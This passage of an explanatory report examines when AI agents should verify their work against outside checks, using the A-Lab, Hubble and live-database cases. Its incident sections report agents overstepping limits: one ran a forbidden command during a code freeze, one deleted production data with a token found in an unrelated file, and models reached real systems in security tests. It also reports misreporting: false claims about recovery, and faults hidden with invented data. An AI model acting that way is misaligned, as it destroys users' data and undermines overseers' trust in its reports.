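One of the clearest cases is a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted structure, layers that contain nickel alternate with layers that don't, which produces a diffraction peak at about 21°. If the metals are disordered, all the layers are the same on average, and their reflections cancel at that angle. The measured pattern had no such peak. The spacing of the atoms also matched a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel, a kind of material that chemists had studied for years. Five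 other products were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

In other cases the X-ray data couldn't distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one. For MgTi₂NiO₆, the two structures give peaks at the same angles with nearly the same heights. Leeman and colleagues preferred the known disordered compound because it explained the data adequately, but they hadn't shown that the ordered one was absent. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordering would have added a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

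The critics argue that the A-Lab looked only for evidence that it had made the target, when it should also have tested whether known compounds, including leftover ingredients, could explain the pattern. Their own analysis is limited because they had neither the samples nor the original data. They reconstructed the measurements from published graphs and didn't claim that their fits were definitive.

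### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve by itself.

Nature has since published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski and colleagues explain that they meant the materials were new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials". The team removed one compound because the software's training data had included it by mistake, and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked this reanalysis.

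These 36 are not the same set as the critics' 36, and the two teams define success differently. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same crystal structure and overall composition. Leeman and colleagues regard the two versions as different materials, because disorder can change properties such as magnetism. The corrected paper no longer includes the claim of 41 discoveries. It does support the claim that the A-Lab can often make its target composition, though the evidence is still only X-ray data.

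### What counts as independent data

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, treats measurement in such laboratories as an independent check, arguing that the agent doesn't control that stage and can't declare a discovery until the result is consistent with one. The A-Lab didn't control how the X-rays scattered, but its own software matched the pattern to compounds, so the identification still depended on the system's assumptions. Scanning the same powder again would have reduced the noise in the data without changing how the software interpreted it.

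A useful second check has to replace the part that might be wrong.

| Source of independent data | What it could have settled at the A-Lab | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another analyst with the same data | Whether the 21° peak was missing | A peak outside the range of the scan |
| A database of known materials | Whether anyone had reported a disordered version | Materials that nobody had entered |
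| Another instrument | Which elements the product contained | Which compound in a mixture contained them |
| Samples kept back, with known contents | How often the software misidentified a powder | Errors that arise only with unfamiliar materials |

The analyst has to be willing to consider other explanations. A second program built on the same assumptions may repeat the error, since separately written programs and separately trained models often make the same mistakes.

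A second instrument helps when two compounds have X-ray patterns too similar to tell apart. The proposed compound CaNi(PO₃)₄, for example, has almost the same pattern as a known nickel phosphate that contains no calcium. An elemental measurement would show whether the powder contained calcium, but the calcium could still be in some other compound in the mixture. Chemists therefore normally want a nearly pure sample before they announce a new material, and Leeman and colleagues consider the A-Lab's 50% threshold anomalous.

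### Newer laboratories

Ceder's group has since built *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), a tool that looks for rival explanations of an X-ray pattern. It searches for every combination of known structures that fits the pattern well, and can compare a desired new material with a mixture of known ones. If several explanations fit, it lists them all and leaves the choice to an expert or another instrument.

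Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 mixtures of commercial powders whose contents they knew. From eight-minute scans, Dara identified all 20 correctly, while Jade, a widely used commercial program, identified 18. They also tested Dara on 20 reaction products from the A-Lab. It accounted for all the peaks in 15 patterns, compared with 16 for a human expert and 7 for Jade. This second comparison is weaker evidence because nobody knew the true contents and the expert had seen Dara's suggestions. Accounting for every peak also doesn't prove that the identification is right, as MgTi₂NiO₆ shows.

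In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Ogawa, 2026), a fixed program calculated a property of 203 thin films from the light they transmitted, and an agent reviewed each result. The agent kept 183 values, recovered 16 by adjusting the program's settings, and returned no value for the remaining four because the data didn't support one.

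In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent ranked oxidants for a chemical reaction. Its ranking matched one from a conventional script, and chemists confirmed its reading of the spectra. These checks are good evidence that the agent interpreted the spectra correctly. But if a robot had put the wrong liquid in a sample, the agent, the script and the chemists could all have read the spectrum correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion about the reaction. *AEGIS* (2026) warns that such failures often corrupt data without triggering an error message, and that later experiments then build on that data. It therefore checks the robot's instructions before the run and monitors the robot during it.

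### The Hubble mirror

The makers of the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror had independent measurements and dismissed them. After the launch in April 1990, astronomers found that the telescope couldn't focus properly. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the fault to a testing device.

The contractor, Perkin-Elmer, polished the 2.4-metre mirror using null correctors, optical instruments that show how far a surface departs from its intended shape. The main one contained two small mirrors and a lens. The lens had to be positioned to within a hundredth of a millimetre, but it was 1.3 mm out of place. Most likely, a technician positioning it meant to reflect light off the end of a measuring rod, but the light bounced off a cap on the rod where the dull coating had broken away. The normal adjustment then couldn't move the lens far enough to reach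 its supposed position, so somebody added spacers.

The finished mirror matched the device's template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light. But the template was wrong, and the mirror's real error was about 0.4 of a wavelength, ten times the permitted amount. More tests with the same device would not have revealed the error.

Two other instruments showed the fault. The inverse null corrector, which imitated a perfect mirror, revealed an error whenever technicians used it to align the main device. A null corrector made only of lenses revealed the error in the finished mirror. Perkin-Elmer blamed the first result on flaws in the inverse device and dismissed the second because the lens-only device was less precise. Its engineers called the main device "certified" and the others "uncertified", but NASA's investigators found no definition of these terms and no record of any certification.

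### Deciding which measurement prevails

An agent that plans to compare two measurements could decide beforehand which one to trust if they disagree. This would stop it from choosing the result it likes better, but it may also make the agent too quick to dismiss the other measurement. Perkin-Elmer's plan, which NASA accepted, relied entirely on the main null corrector, and that made it easier to dismiss the other two.

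Preferring the more precise instrument makes sense when the disagreement is small. The main device was supposed to be accurate to 0.01 of a wavelength. NASA's investigators later found that the lens-only device was accurate to 0.02 and the inverse device to 0.14. Two instruments accurate to within *a* and *b* should give results that differ by no more than *a* + *b*, which is 0.03 for the main and lens-only devices. An error of 0.4 was far too large for that, so at least one of the instruments had to be faulty.

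The agent should therefore work out in advance how large a difference the known errors could explain. If the measurements differ by no more than that, it can accept the more precise one, but if they differ by more, it should accept neither until someone has found the fault. For Hubble, this would have meant measuring the position of the lens again. The original rod no longer fitted into the assembled device, but in 1990 the investigators found the error by two other methods.

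A rough check can be enough to catch an error this large. Testing the complete telescope at full accuracy would have cost about as much as its optical assembly, but NASA concluded that a much less demanding test could have revealed the fault. Kodak had also made a backup mirror using different tests, but nobody used that mirror or its test equipment for a comparison. An advisory group recommended simple checks for gross errors, but the project was over budget and behind schedule, and managers didn't seriously consider them.

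### A successful result ruled inconclusive

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the Institute of Science Tokyo that studied microscopic magnetic defects in diamond, which respond to sequences of microwave pulses. One agent, acting as the principal investigator, proved that *L*² + 1 calibration measurements are enough to predict the response to any sequence of up to *L* pulses that differ only in phase. Ten measurements are therefore enough for three pulses. To test the result, the agents would make ten measurements and use them to predict four others that they had kept back.

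The principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same four values as the new law, so agreement with the measurements would have been no evidence for the law. In the revised design, interpolation predicted zero for one combination of the four values, while the law predicted a clearly nonzero value. The agents fixed their predictions and ten accuracy criteria before analysing the withheld measurements. They also specified that a run would be inconclusive if any control failed, however accurate the predictions were.

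The first full run met all ten criteria but failed two controls, which compared measurements that should have been equal. The signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning and jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the room lights. The principal investigator ruled the run inconclusive. The agents changed the order and timing of the measurements, kept the same criteria, and ran the experiment again for six hours. This time all the controls passed, and the combined value was 40.0 ± 0.4, compared with a predicted 39.7 ± 1.3 (both in thousandths of the signal unit).

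The controls couldn't show whether the law was right, but they could stop the agents from accepting the result. Perkin-Elmer could have used its two less precise instruments in the same way. The diamond experiment still depended on one apparatus, which people had built and supplied with safety limits, so repeating it in another laboratory would be a stronger check.

The A-Lab could have used a similar rule and treated a result as inconclusive if known materials explained the pattern about as well as the target did. A person or a second instrument would then have had to examine the doubtful products before anyone announced them as new.

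## Damage to live systems and how to limit it

Letting an agent check a company's live systems is risky because the access it needs often lets it change them too. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of two companies. Both agents caused the damage by making a change based on an assumption that another check could have corrected, not by checking the system.

### An empty query at Replit

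Replit builds and hosts apps that people describe in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He ordered a code freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, and by SaaStr's count warned it eleven times in capital letters.

The agent then queried the database and got nothing back. heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's explanation that it had run a command without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". The command, "db:push", normally changes a database's structure to match the app's code, which can delete tables. The database's records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies were gone.

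The agent could reach this data because Replit then used one database for testing, previews and the published app, which SaaStr hadn't realised. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saying that the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. According to heise, the data was real but the app was only a demonstration, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

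The query that returned nothing was itself a harmless check on a live system. A query can return nothing because a table has no rows, but also because it requested the wrong data or failed. Counting the rows in each table would have helped distinguish these cases without changing anything. But Lemkin had forbidden all changes, so the agent should not have run the command even if a count had confirmed that the database was empty.

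The false statement about recovery had a different cause. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. It should have told Lemkin it didn't know. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

### A deleted volume at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a version of the system meant for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then destroyed the company's production data.

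The agent found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. It needed an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, and didn't know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request, which deleted the volume and the live database on it in nine seconds.

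When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether other environments used the same volume and had not read Railway's documentation on the subject.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports.

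Crane and Railway disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that nobody could limit what a token was allowed to do, and that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, though the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. He added that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. These safeguards may well have existed as he describes, but they did little to help a customer who couldn't find them.

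| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observed | A query that returned nothing | Login details that did not match |
| What it apparently assumed | The database was empty | The volume belonged only to staging |
| What it did | Ran a command that changed the database | Deleted the volume |
| What gave it the power | One database for testing and real use | A token for the whole account |
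| A harmless look | Count the rows in each table | Find out which environments used the volume |
| What people lost | About 100 hours of work | Several days of disruption |

The row of assumptions is the least certain because it relies on what the agents wrote afterwards. The commands and their results are much better established. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model can produce a convincing confession without real insight into what went wrong, and that agents sometimes write what they expect a user to want.

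Even if the PocketOS agent had used the token from the unrelated file only to look up the volume, it would have been using access that nobody had given it for that purpose. It could instead have read the documentation or the project's own settings, or asked Crane.

These two cases also can't show that checking a live system is usually safe, because the news covers deleted databases but probably not an agent that slows down a website with its queries.

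### Real systems and test systems

The PocketOS agent treated a live volume as part of a test system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and Moyo's *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (2026) report a similar mistake in security testing. In the course of more than 141,000 evaluation runs, Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations and treated them as part of the exercise. An agent therefore has to check whether the systems it is working on are real, as it would check any other assumption.

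Labels are a poor guide to which database an agent is connected to. Replit warns in its current documentation that a workspace may have "REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT" set to "production" while connected to the development database. Both environments store the database address under the same name, but with different values. An agent that reads only the names could mistake the development database for the production one, or the reverse.

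Replit suggests two better checks. A user can create something in the published app, such as an order, and look for it in the database that is supposed to be live. The user can also compare the address the published app connects to with that database's address. An agent about to change what it thinks is a test database could first look there for an order just placed on the live site. If it finds the order, it should stop.

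Copies need the same scrutiny, because a copied app can still be connected to the original's data. On Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the two apps and their published versions all used one database. An agent told to experiment freely in the copy could have damaged the original. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026.

If an agent still can't tell whether a system is real or a test, it should assume the system is real. Treating a test system as real wastes some time, but treating a real system as a test can destroy a company's records.

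### From reading records to full release

An agent can get evidence about real conditions without trying its work on every user at once. The options below are ordered from least to most exposure, meaning how much the new work is involved in real use. Suppose an agent has rewritten the part of a car rental system that calculates booking prices.

| Option | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
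|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only queries | The agent reads live records, and the new code doesn't run | What the real data looks like | How the new code behaves |
| Replay of recorded traffic | The new code processes past requests | Differences from the old results | Requests that the recording lacks |
| Replica | The new code runs in a copy of the system and can change it | Faults in how the parts work together | Ways in which the copy differs from the original |
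| Shadow copy | The new code receives current requests, but users get only the old code's answers | Unexpected requests and the effect of current load | Users' reactions, and any action the copy must not perform |
| Release to a small group | Some users depend on the new code | Users' reactions and some unstated wishes | Rare faults |
| Gradual release | The group grows in steps | Rarer faults and the effects of scale | Faults that later changes will cause |

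The agent could use read-only queries to check how many bookings last longer than a month, or whether any have a return date earlier than the pick-up date. The answers may correct its assumptions about the data before it writes any code. But read-only access is reliable only if the system enforces it. In many databases, a query that appears only to read data can call a stored function that changes it. Giving the agent an account with read-only permission blocks such calls. Replit's agent can no longer modify the live database and reads from a constantly updated copy instead. Recent changes can take a moment to reach the copy, so an order missing from it may already be in the live database.

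The agent can replay recorded traffic by running last month's booking requests through the old and new code and comparing the prices. The recording will include odd requests that nobody would have thought to invent, but it will miss any that customers didn't make that month. The key-value store that worked only with whole-number keys passed because its recorded traffic contained no other kind. Replay is also awkward when a request depends on the previous response. If the new code quoted a higher price, a real customer might switch to a smaller car, but the recorded requests would still be for the original one.

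In a replica, the agent can make bookings, cancel them and break things. Replit offers a temporary copy of the live environment in which users can check that existing data survived a change to the database and that queries haven't become slower. A replica must be separate from the live system. If it contains a working token for that system, as PocketOS's files did, a mistake can still do harm. The agent also can't fully test payments in a replica that has only a stand-in for the payment company.

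A shadow copy receives each real booking request at the same moment as the live system, but its answers go only to the engineers. This tests the new code on current customers' requests at their real volume. The copy must not carry out actions, because if it also charged customers' cards, they would pay twice. The charging step therefore stays untested, although it is one of the steps where a fault would matter most. The shadow copy also can't show whether customers will accept the new prices, because customers never see its answers.

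Release to a small group, such as the customers of one branch, is the first step at which the new code can harm someone and at which people can object to it. Their objections can reveal requirements that replay would miss. Krentsel and colleagues observe that people often find out what they want by seeing a system in use, and give the example of someone who realises only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund that refunds need human approval.

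A trial with a small group can easily miss a rare fault. If the new code gets one booking in 1,000 wrong, a trial with 500 bookings has only about a 39% chance of including a faulty one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). With 3,000 bookings, the chance is about 95%, but somebody still has to notice the wrong price. The group may also be unrepresentative, especially if it is made up of the company's own staff.

In a gradual release, the company might start with 1% of customers, then expand to 10%, half and all of them, stopping if errors or complaints increase. A program can still fail after a successful release. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a program runs correctly until an update to other software on the machine leaves it too little memory. They propose a second loop around the usual cycle of coding and testing, in which people and agents watch the released program for misbehaviour, limit its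 effects, and use what they learn to revise the requirements, assumptions or tests.

### A tested way back

A gradual release protects people only if the company can undo it. Reinstalling the old code is relatively easy, but that code may not be able to read records the new code has written, and it can't restore a database column the new code deleted. Some changes can't be gradual. If all customers share one database, deleting a column affects everyone at once.

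Testing a backup means restoring it into a replica and checking how many records it contains and how recent they are. If PocketOS had tried this in March, it would have learned which backups it could restore without Railway's help, and might have found out before the emergency that its own backups were too old or that it needed a copy stored elsewhere.

Allowing more time to undo a mistake can also limit the damage. Before the PocketOS incident, someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly had none. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Replit keeps a removed live database for seven days, after which nobody can recover it. These delays work better for a deletion that halts a business, which somebody will notice within minutes, than for a fault that slowly corrupts old records.

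A person's approval can be another safeguard, if the person understands what they are approving. Replit's agent can't edit the live database directly, but its changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the user's approval. A renamed column is easy to get wrong, because the system drops the data in the old column unless the user confirms that the change is a rename.

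### Side effects of looking

A check can do harm even if the agent doesn't mean to change anything, most clearly when the check isn't really read-only. An agent that submits a live booking form to see if it works may send a confirmation email, reserve a car that a customer wanted and charge a card. Cancelling the booking frees the car, but the email has already been sent. Some links also cancel a subscription or approve a request as soon as somebody opens them.

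Reading can also cost money. Replit's live databases go idle after five minutes without a query, and Replit stops charging for computing until the next one. An agent that checked a record every four minutes would keep the database running and its owner paying around the clock. Checking once after each change would cost much less and might be just as informative.

An agent's queries also use capacity that customers need. A database accepts only a limited number of connections at once, and Replit's advice on connection errors lists slow queries that hold connections open among the common causes. An agent that searches millions of records at midday could therefore prevent people from making bookings, even though it changes no records. Reading from a separate copy of the database or running the search at night avoids most of this problem.

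Checks on live systems can also expose private data, which is a less visible problem. If an agent queries ten complete customer records, those customers' details go to the company that runs the model, and perhaps into the logs of several other systems. The agent can often use a narrower query. For example, to find out whether any bookings lack an email address, it only needs to count the ones that do. Passwords can leak the same way. Replit tells users to compare database addresses themselves and not to paste them into a chat, because the addresses include the password.

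Recorded traffic, replicas and shadow copies put personal data in more places, often with weaker protection than the live system. Companies can replace names and card numbers with invented ones, but this can remove the unusual details that make real data useful. If a fault appears only with surnames that contain an apostrophe, replacing every surname with "Smith" will hide it.

### What developers ask of their models

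Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance on how their models should behave, and both cover situations like these.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because that is when stopping to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay. Since waiting can waste a lot of time on a long task, Anthropic suggests that Claude look for ways to ask questions while it continues other work, or make choices that people can easily see and reverse. Claude should also stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and use its access responsibly. If it is tempted to conclude that a situation isn't real, it should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real.

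OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) separates two ways an agent can do harm, which correspond closely to misunderstandings and slips. The agent may misread the task and, for example, delete the user's files. To avoid this, OpenAI advises agents to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. Or the agent may understand the task but carry it out badly, in which case it can reduce the damage by controlling side effects, staying within its bounds and expressing uncertainty.

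OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model should minimise harm by respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of its actions. It should also be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. The update adds guidance on oversight and on using context to work out what people intend.

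Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Advice to ask when uncertain might not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent may have had no doubt that the volume belonged to staging. A rule based on the kind of action, such as asking before deleting any stored data, applies even when the agent doesn't realize it is guessing. Anthropic's advice on destructive actions is closer to this kind of rule.

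Neither kind of guidance always works. The agent at PocketOS ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after Anthropic had published the constitution. It also had instructions never to run destructive commands in git, the program that keeps the history of the code, unless the user asked. It deleted the volume without using git. Lemkin's agent had already received its answer eleven times. Crane concludes that written rules are only advice and that the systems an agent uses have to enforce the limits. He wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. He also suggests typing the volume's name as confirmation, but this would be weaker because an agent could supply the name as easily as it supplied the volume's identification number.

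Technical limits do less to ensure honest reporting, because no permission setting stops an agent from writing something false. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made. Replit's agent fell well short of this even before the deletion. Lemkin said it had covered up faults with invented data and falsely reported that nearly everything was working.

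In a useful report, the agent separates what it observed from what it inferred and lists what it didn't test. After the replay of rental bookings, for example, the agent might write that the new code gave the same price for all but 12 of 40,000 recorded requests, that it hadn't found the cause of the 12 differences, and that it hadn't tested payments. At Replit, the agent could accurately have reported that a query had returned nothing and that it didn't know why. Lemkin could then have checked the database himself.

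## When an outside check is worth its cost and risk

At Replit and PocketOS, a harmless look at the live system would have taken seconds and might have prevented days of trouble. Other outside checks took hours of expert work. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | What was wrong | Check that could show it | Cost of the check | What the check could damage | Was its verdict independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
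| Models testing their own programs | Wrong expected results led models to change correct code | The benchmark's own tests | Little to run, but somebody had to work out correct answers | Nothing | Yes |
| Separate checker for three small services | The builder's tests left out required behaviour | Tests by a fresh copy of the model | About 126,000 tokens per run | Nothing directly, but false alarms blocked correct programs | Partly (same model and specification) |
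| App-building agents | Controls did nothing when used | An evaluator using the app in a browser | $10 of a $125 build | Little, as the apps had no users yet | Partly (real app, but the same model judged it) |
| C compiler | Some programs compiled wrongly | Comparison with established compilers | Computer time, and work on each difference | Nothing outside a sealed-off environment | Mostly (the older compilers have bugs too) |
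| Customer-service agents | Missing, wrong or extra entries in the records | Comparison with the correct final records | A few queries, but somebody had to specify the correct records | Nothing, if the check only reads | Yes, unless the agent supplies the expected records |
| Patches for open-source projects | Patches passed the tests but were faulty or badly written | Review by maintainers | Hours of expert time | Nothing | Yes, but reviewers' standards vary |
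| The A-Lab | Software took known materials for new ones | Analysis by outside chemists, or another instrument | Expert or instrument time | At most some of the sample | Yes for the interpretation, but the chemists used the same X-ray data |
| Live databases | Agents made wrong assumptions about what they were changing | Counting rows, or finding out which systems used the volume | Seconds | Little, if the check only reads | Yes |

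A check against the real world isn't independent if the agent also supplies the expected result. The A-Lab's software had this problem, and so does a customer-service agent that rereads its own unapproved refund. The compiler project's check was better because both the kernel and the trusted compiler came from outside the project.

Running a check often cost less than the other work involved. When Anthropic's agents built the music production program, three rounds of browser testing cost $10.39, but the two rounds of repairs that followed cost $42.77. In other cases, most of the expense came from working out the right result. The compiler's agents avoided much of that work because other people had already built and debugged GCC. The maintainers in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) were paid by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews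 highly.

An independent verdict can also be too strict. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) points out that ThinkingBox-Bench fails an agent that makes the correct decision but records it with nonstandard field values. Those values are a real fault if another program relies on the field, but otherwise the failing verdict may be a false alarm.

Only the agents on live systems did serious damage. Carlini ran the compiler's agents in containers, which isolate them from the rest of the computer, and advises others not to run such a loop directly on their own machines.

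### The value of information

Decision theorists judge whether a check is worthwhile by the value of information, which is the benefit of learning something before making a choice. The usual measure is the expected gain in money, for which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a 1959 work by Schlaifer.

For an agent's work, the rule is to check when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* + *d* × *D*.

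Here *p* is the chance that the work is faulty, and *s* is the share of faults the check finds, so *p* × *s* is the chance that the check finds a fault. *L* is the loss avoided by finding a fault, minus the cost of repair. *c* is the cost of the check, *d* is the chance that it does damage, and *D* is the size of the damage.

In the earlier invented example, *p* is 12.1%, because 110 of the 910 pieces that passed the agent's first batch of tests were faulty.

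Suppose a check on the live system finds 80% of these faults, which gives it a 9.7% chance of finding one in any given piece. If an undetected fault costs $5,000, the check avoids an average loss of about $484. It costs $20 to run, and its 0.1% chance of doing $100,000 of damage adds $100 to the expected cost. The expected net gain is about $364.

Checking against a harmless replica, which also costs $20 but finds only half the faults, gains about $282. The live check is therefore better, but only while it is unlikely to cause harm.

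| Chance that the live check does damage | Average result of the live check | Average result of the replica | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | gains $364 | gains $282 | Live check |
| 0.3% | gains $164 | gains $282 | Replica |
| 1% | loses $536 | gains $282 | Replica |

The replica is better than the live check once the chance of damage passes about 0.18%. Above about 0.46%, the live check is worse than no outside check.

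False alarms reduce the gain. Sion and April's checker blocked eight of 15 correct programs. If the live check rejected correct work that often, and each false alarm cost $100 of somebody's time, its gain would fall by about $47. That loss is minor when an undetected fault costs $5,000, but would be significant if one cost $200.

An agent can also use both checks. Krentsel and colleagues recommend starting with approximations that take few resources and moving on to more realistic checks that take more. Work that fails an early check doesn't go on to the later ones. For the key-value store, they suggest a mathematical model of its queues, then a simulated workload, then recorded traffic, and finally a release to a few users.

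Whether using the replica first is worthwhile depends on how much the two checks overlap. If the live check finds 80% of the faults the replica missed, using the replica first gives a total gain of about $411. But if the replica finds only faults that the live check would have found, the total is about $351, less than the gain from the live check alone. The calculation leaves out the damage the replica may prevent by keeping some faulty work off the live system, where faulty work is probably more likely than correct work to do harm.

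### Estimating the damage

The chance and size of the damage are usually the hardest numbers to estimate, because an agent may base its estimates on the same misunderstanding that shaped its work. The PocketOS agent assumed that the volume belonged only to a test system, so it would presumably have estimated the possible damage as near zero.

Judging the risk by what the agent's access allows is safer than judging it by what the agent intends. Anyone who knew what the PocketOS token allowed could have seen that one mistaken command might destroy the live data. Read-only access would have reduced both *d* and *D* without anyone having to estimate them.

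The rule also treats a 0.1% chance of losing $100,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $100. That may be reasonable for a large company that runs thousands of checks, but a small firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $100,000 should give that loss extra weight.

### Proceeding, checking or declining

A check is worth something only if its result could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent in the example will release its work whatever the live check shows. Its expected loss before the check is about $604. A clean result lowers that to $134 and a detected fault raises it to $5,000, but the average, weighted by the probability of each result, is still $604. The agent has spent $20 and put the database at risk without reducing its expected loss.

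Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, apply this principle to agents that rely on stored information, such as a customer's address saved 60 days ago. That address may be good enough for sending printed documents but not something valuable. They prove that when the check is imperfect, an agent can go from proceeding, to checking first, to declining without a check as the possible loss grows.

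In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 stored addresses are wrong. Each check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Holding a parcel until a person can sort out the address costs $50. The checks confirm 820 addresses, including 10 that are wrong, and reject the other 180.

| Policy | Cost for 1,000 parcels, if each one sent to a wrong address loses *L* |
|---|---|
| Send every parcel | 100*L* |
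| Check, then hold the parcels with rejected addresses | $10,000 + 10*L* |
| Hold every parcel | $50,000 |

Sending without a check is cheapest if a lost parcel costs less than about $111. Between $111 and $4,000, checking is cheapest. Above $4,000, sending is too expensive even after a check, because 1.2% of confirmed addresses are wrong, so the agent should hold the parcel without paying the dollar for a check. A more reliable check would raise the $4,000 limit.

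Wang and colleagues built a program that makes such decisions before an agent acts, and tested it on 640 simulated cases, each run three times. Its checks cost a third less than those of a simpler policy with the same information, and neither approved any harmful actions. Running every available check cost more than either and still led to a harmful-action rate of 23.7%, presumably because some facts were impossible to check and some checks gave wrong answers. But Wang and colleagues' program let only 44% of proposed actions proceed, compared with 63% under the policy of checking everything, although the agents completed about the same share of tasks.

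For an agent that only has to answer a question, the main downside of an outside check may be delay. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the chance of being right after a search by a discount factor for the time the search takes. If a search would make the agent 90% likely to be right and the discount factor is 0.8, the agent should search only if it is currently less than 72% sure of its answer.

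### Signs that call for an outside check

An agent rarely knows how likely its work is to be faulty, but it can notice when its tests are weaker evidence than usual. The cases suggest several signs of this, each pointing to a particular kind of check.

| Sign | Why passing tests may mean little | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The expected values came from the code | The tests repeat the code's mistakes | A written rule, an older program or a person who knows the answer |
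| The agent has never observed an external service it relies on | The service may behave differently from its documentation | One harmless request, then a look at what the service stored |
| The tests use stand-ins for other systems | A stand-in may accept what the real system refuses | A realistic replica, or a small trial on the real system |
| The result is much better than expected | The work may exploit a weakness in the test | Fresh inputs, and a person or agent who reads how it works |
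| Two sensible readings of the task lead to different results | The tests follow only one of them | A question to somebody who can decide |
| The case is unlike any the agent has handled | Earlier successes say little about it | Approval from a person |

Expected values copied from the code are a strong sign that an outside check is worth running, because they can make a passing test worthless. If every expected value in the example had been copied this way, even the slips would have passed, and the chance of a fault would still be 20% after testing. The gain from the live check would then be $680 instead of $364, and the gain from the replica would be $480 instead of $282.

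An agent should be suspicious of a surprisingly good result even if cheating is rare. Suppose that, out of 1,000 revisions of a key-value store, two really make it six times faster and eight only appear to, because they exploit the benchmark. Fewer than 1% of the revisions are false successes, but they make up 80% of the apparent sixfold gains. The agent should find out where such a gain came from before building on it.

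Krentsel and colleagues suggest that agents look for ambiguity before release by constructing unusual cases where different readings of the requirements lead to different results. After release, an agent should ask a person when past decisions don't clearly show what to do, such as when it handles its first four-figure refund.

### Familiar tasks and stronger models

There is a good case against making outside checks routine. At the example's costs, the live check pays for itself only if there is at least a 3% chance that the work is faulty, and the replica only if the chance is at least 0.8%. On a task that a model gets right 99 times in 100, on average the live check would lose $80 and the replica would gain $5.

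As models improve, fewer tasks justify an outside check, as Anthropic found with its browser evaluator. It recommends re-examining such setups whenever a new model comes out, because each part is based on an assumption about what the model can't do by itself, which may no longer hold.

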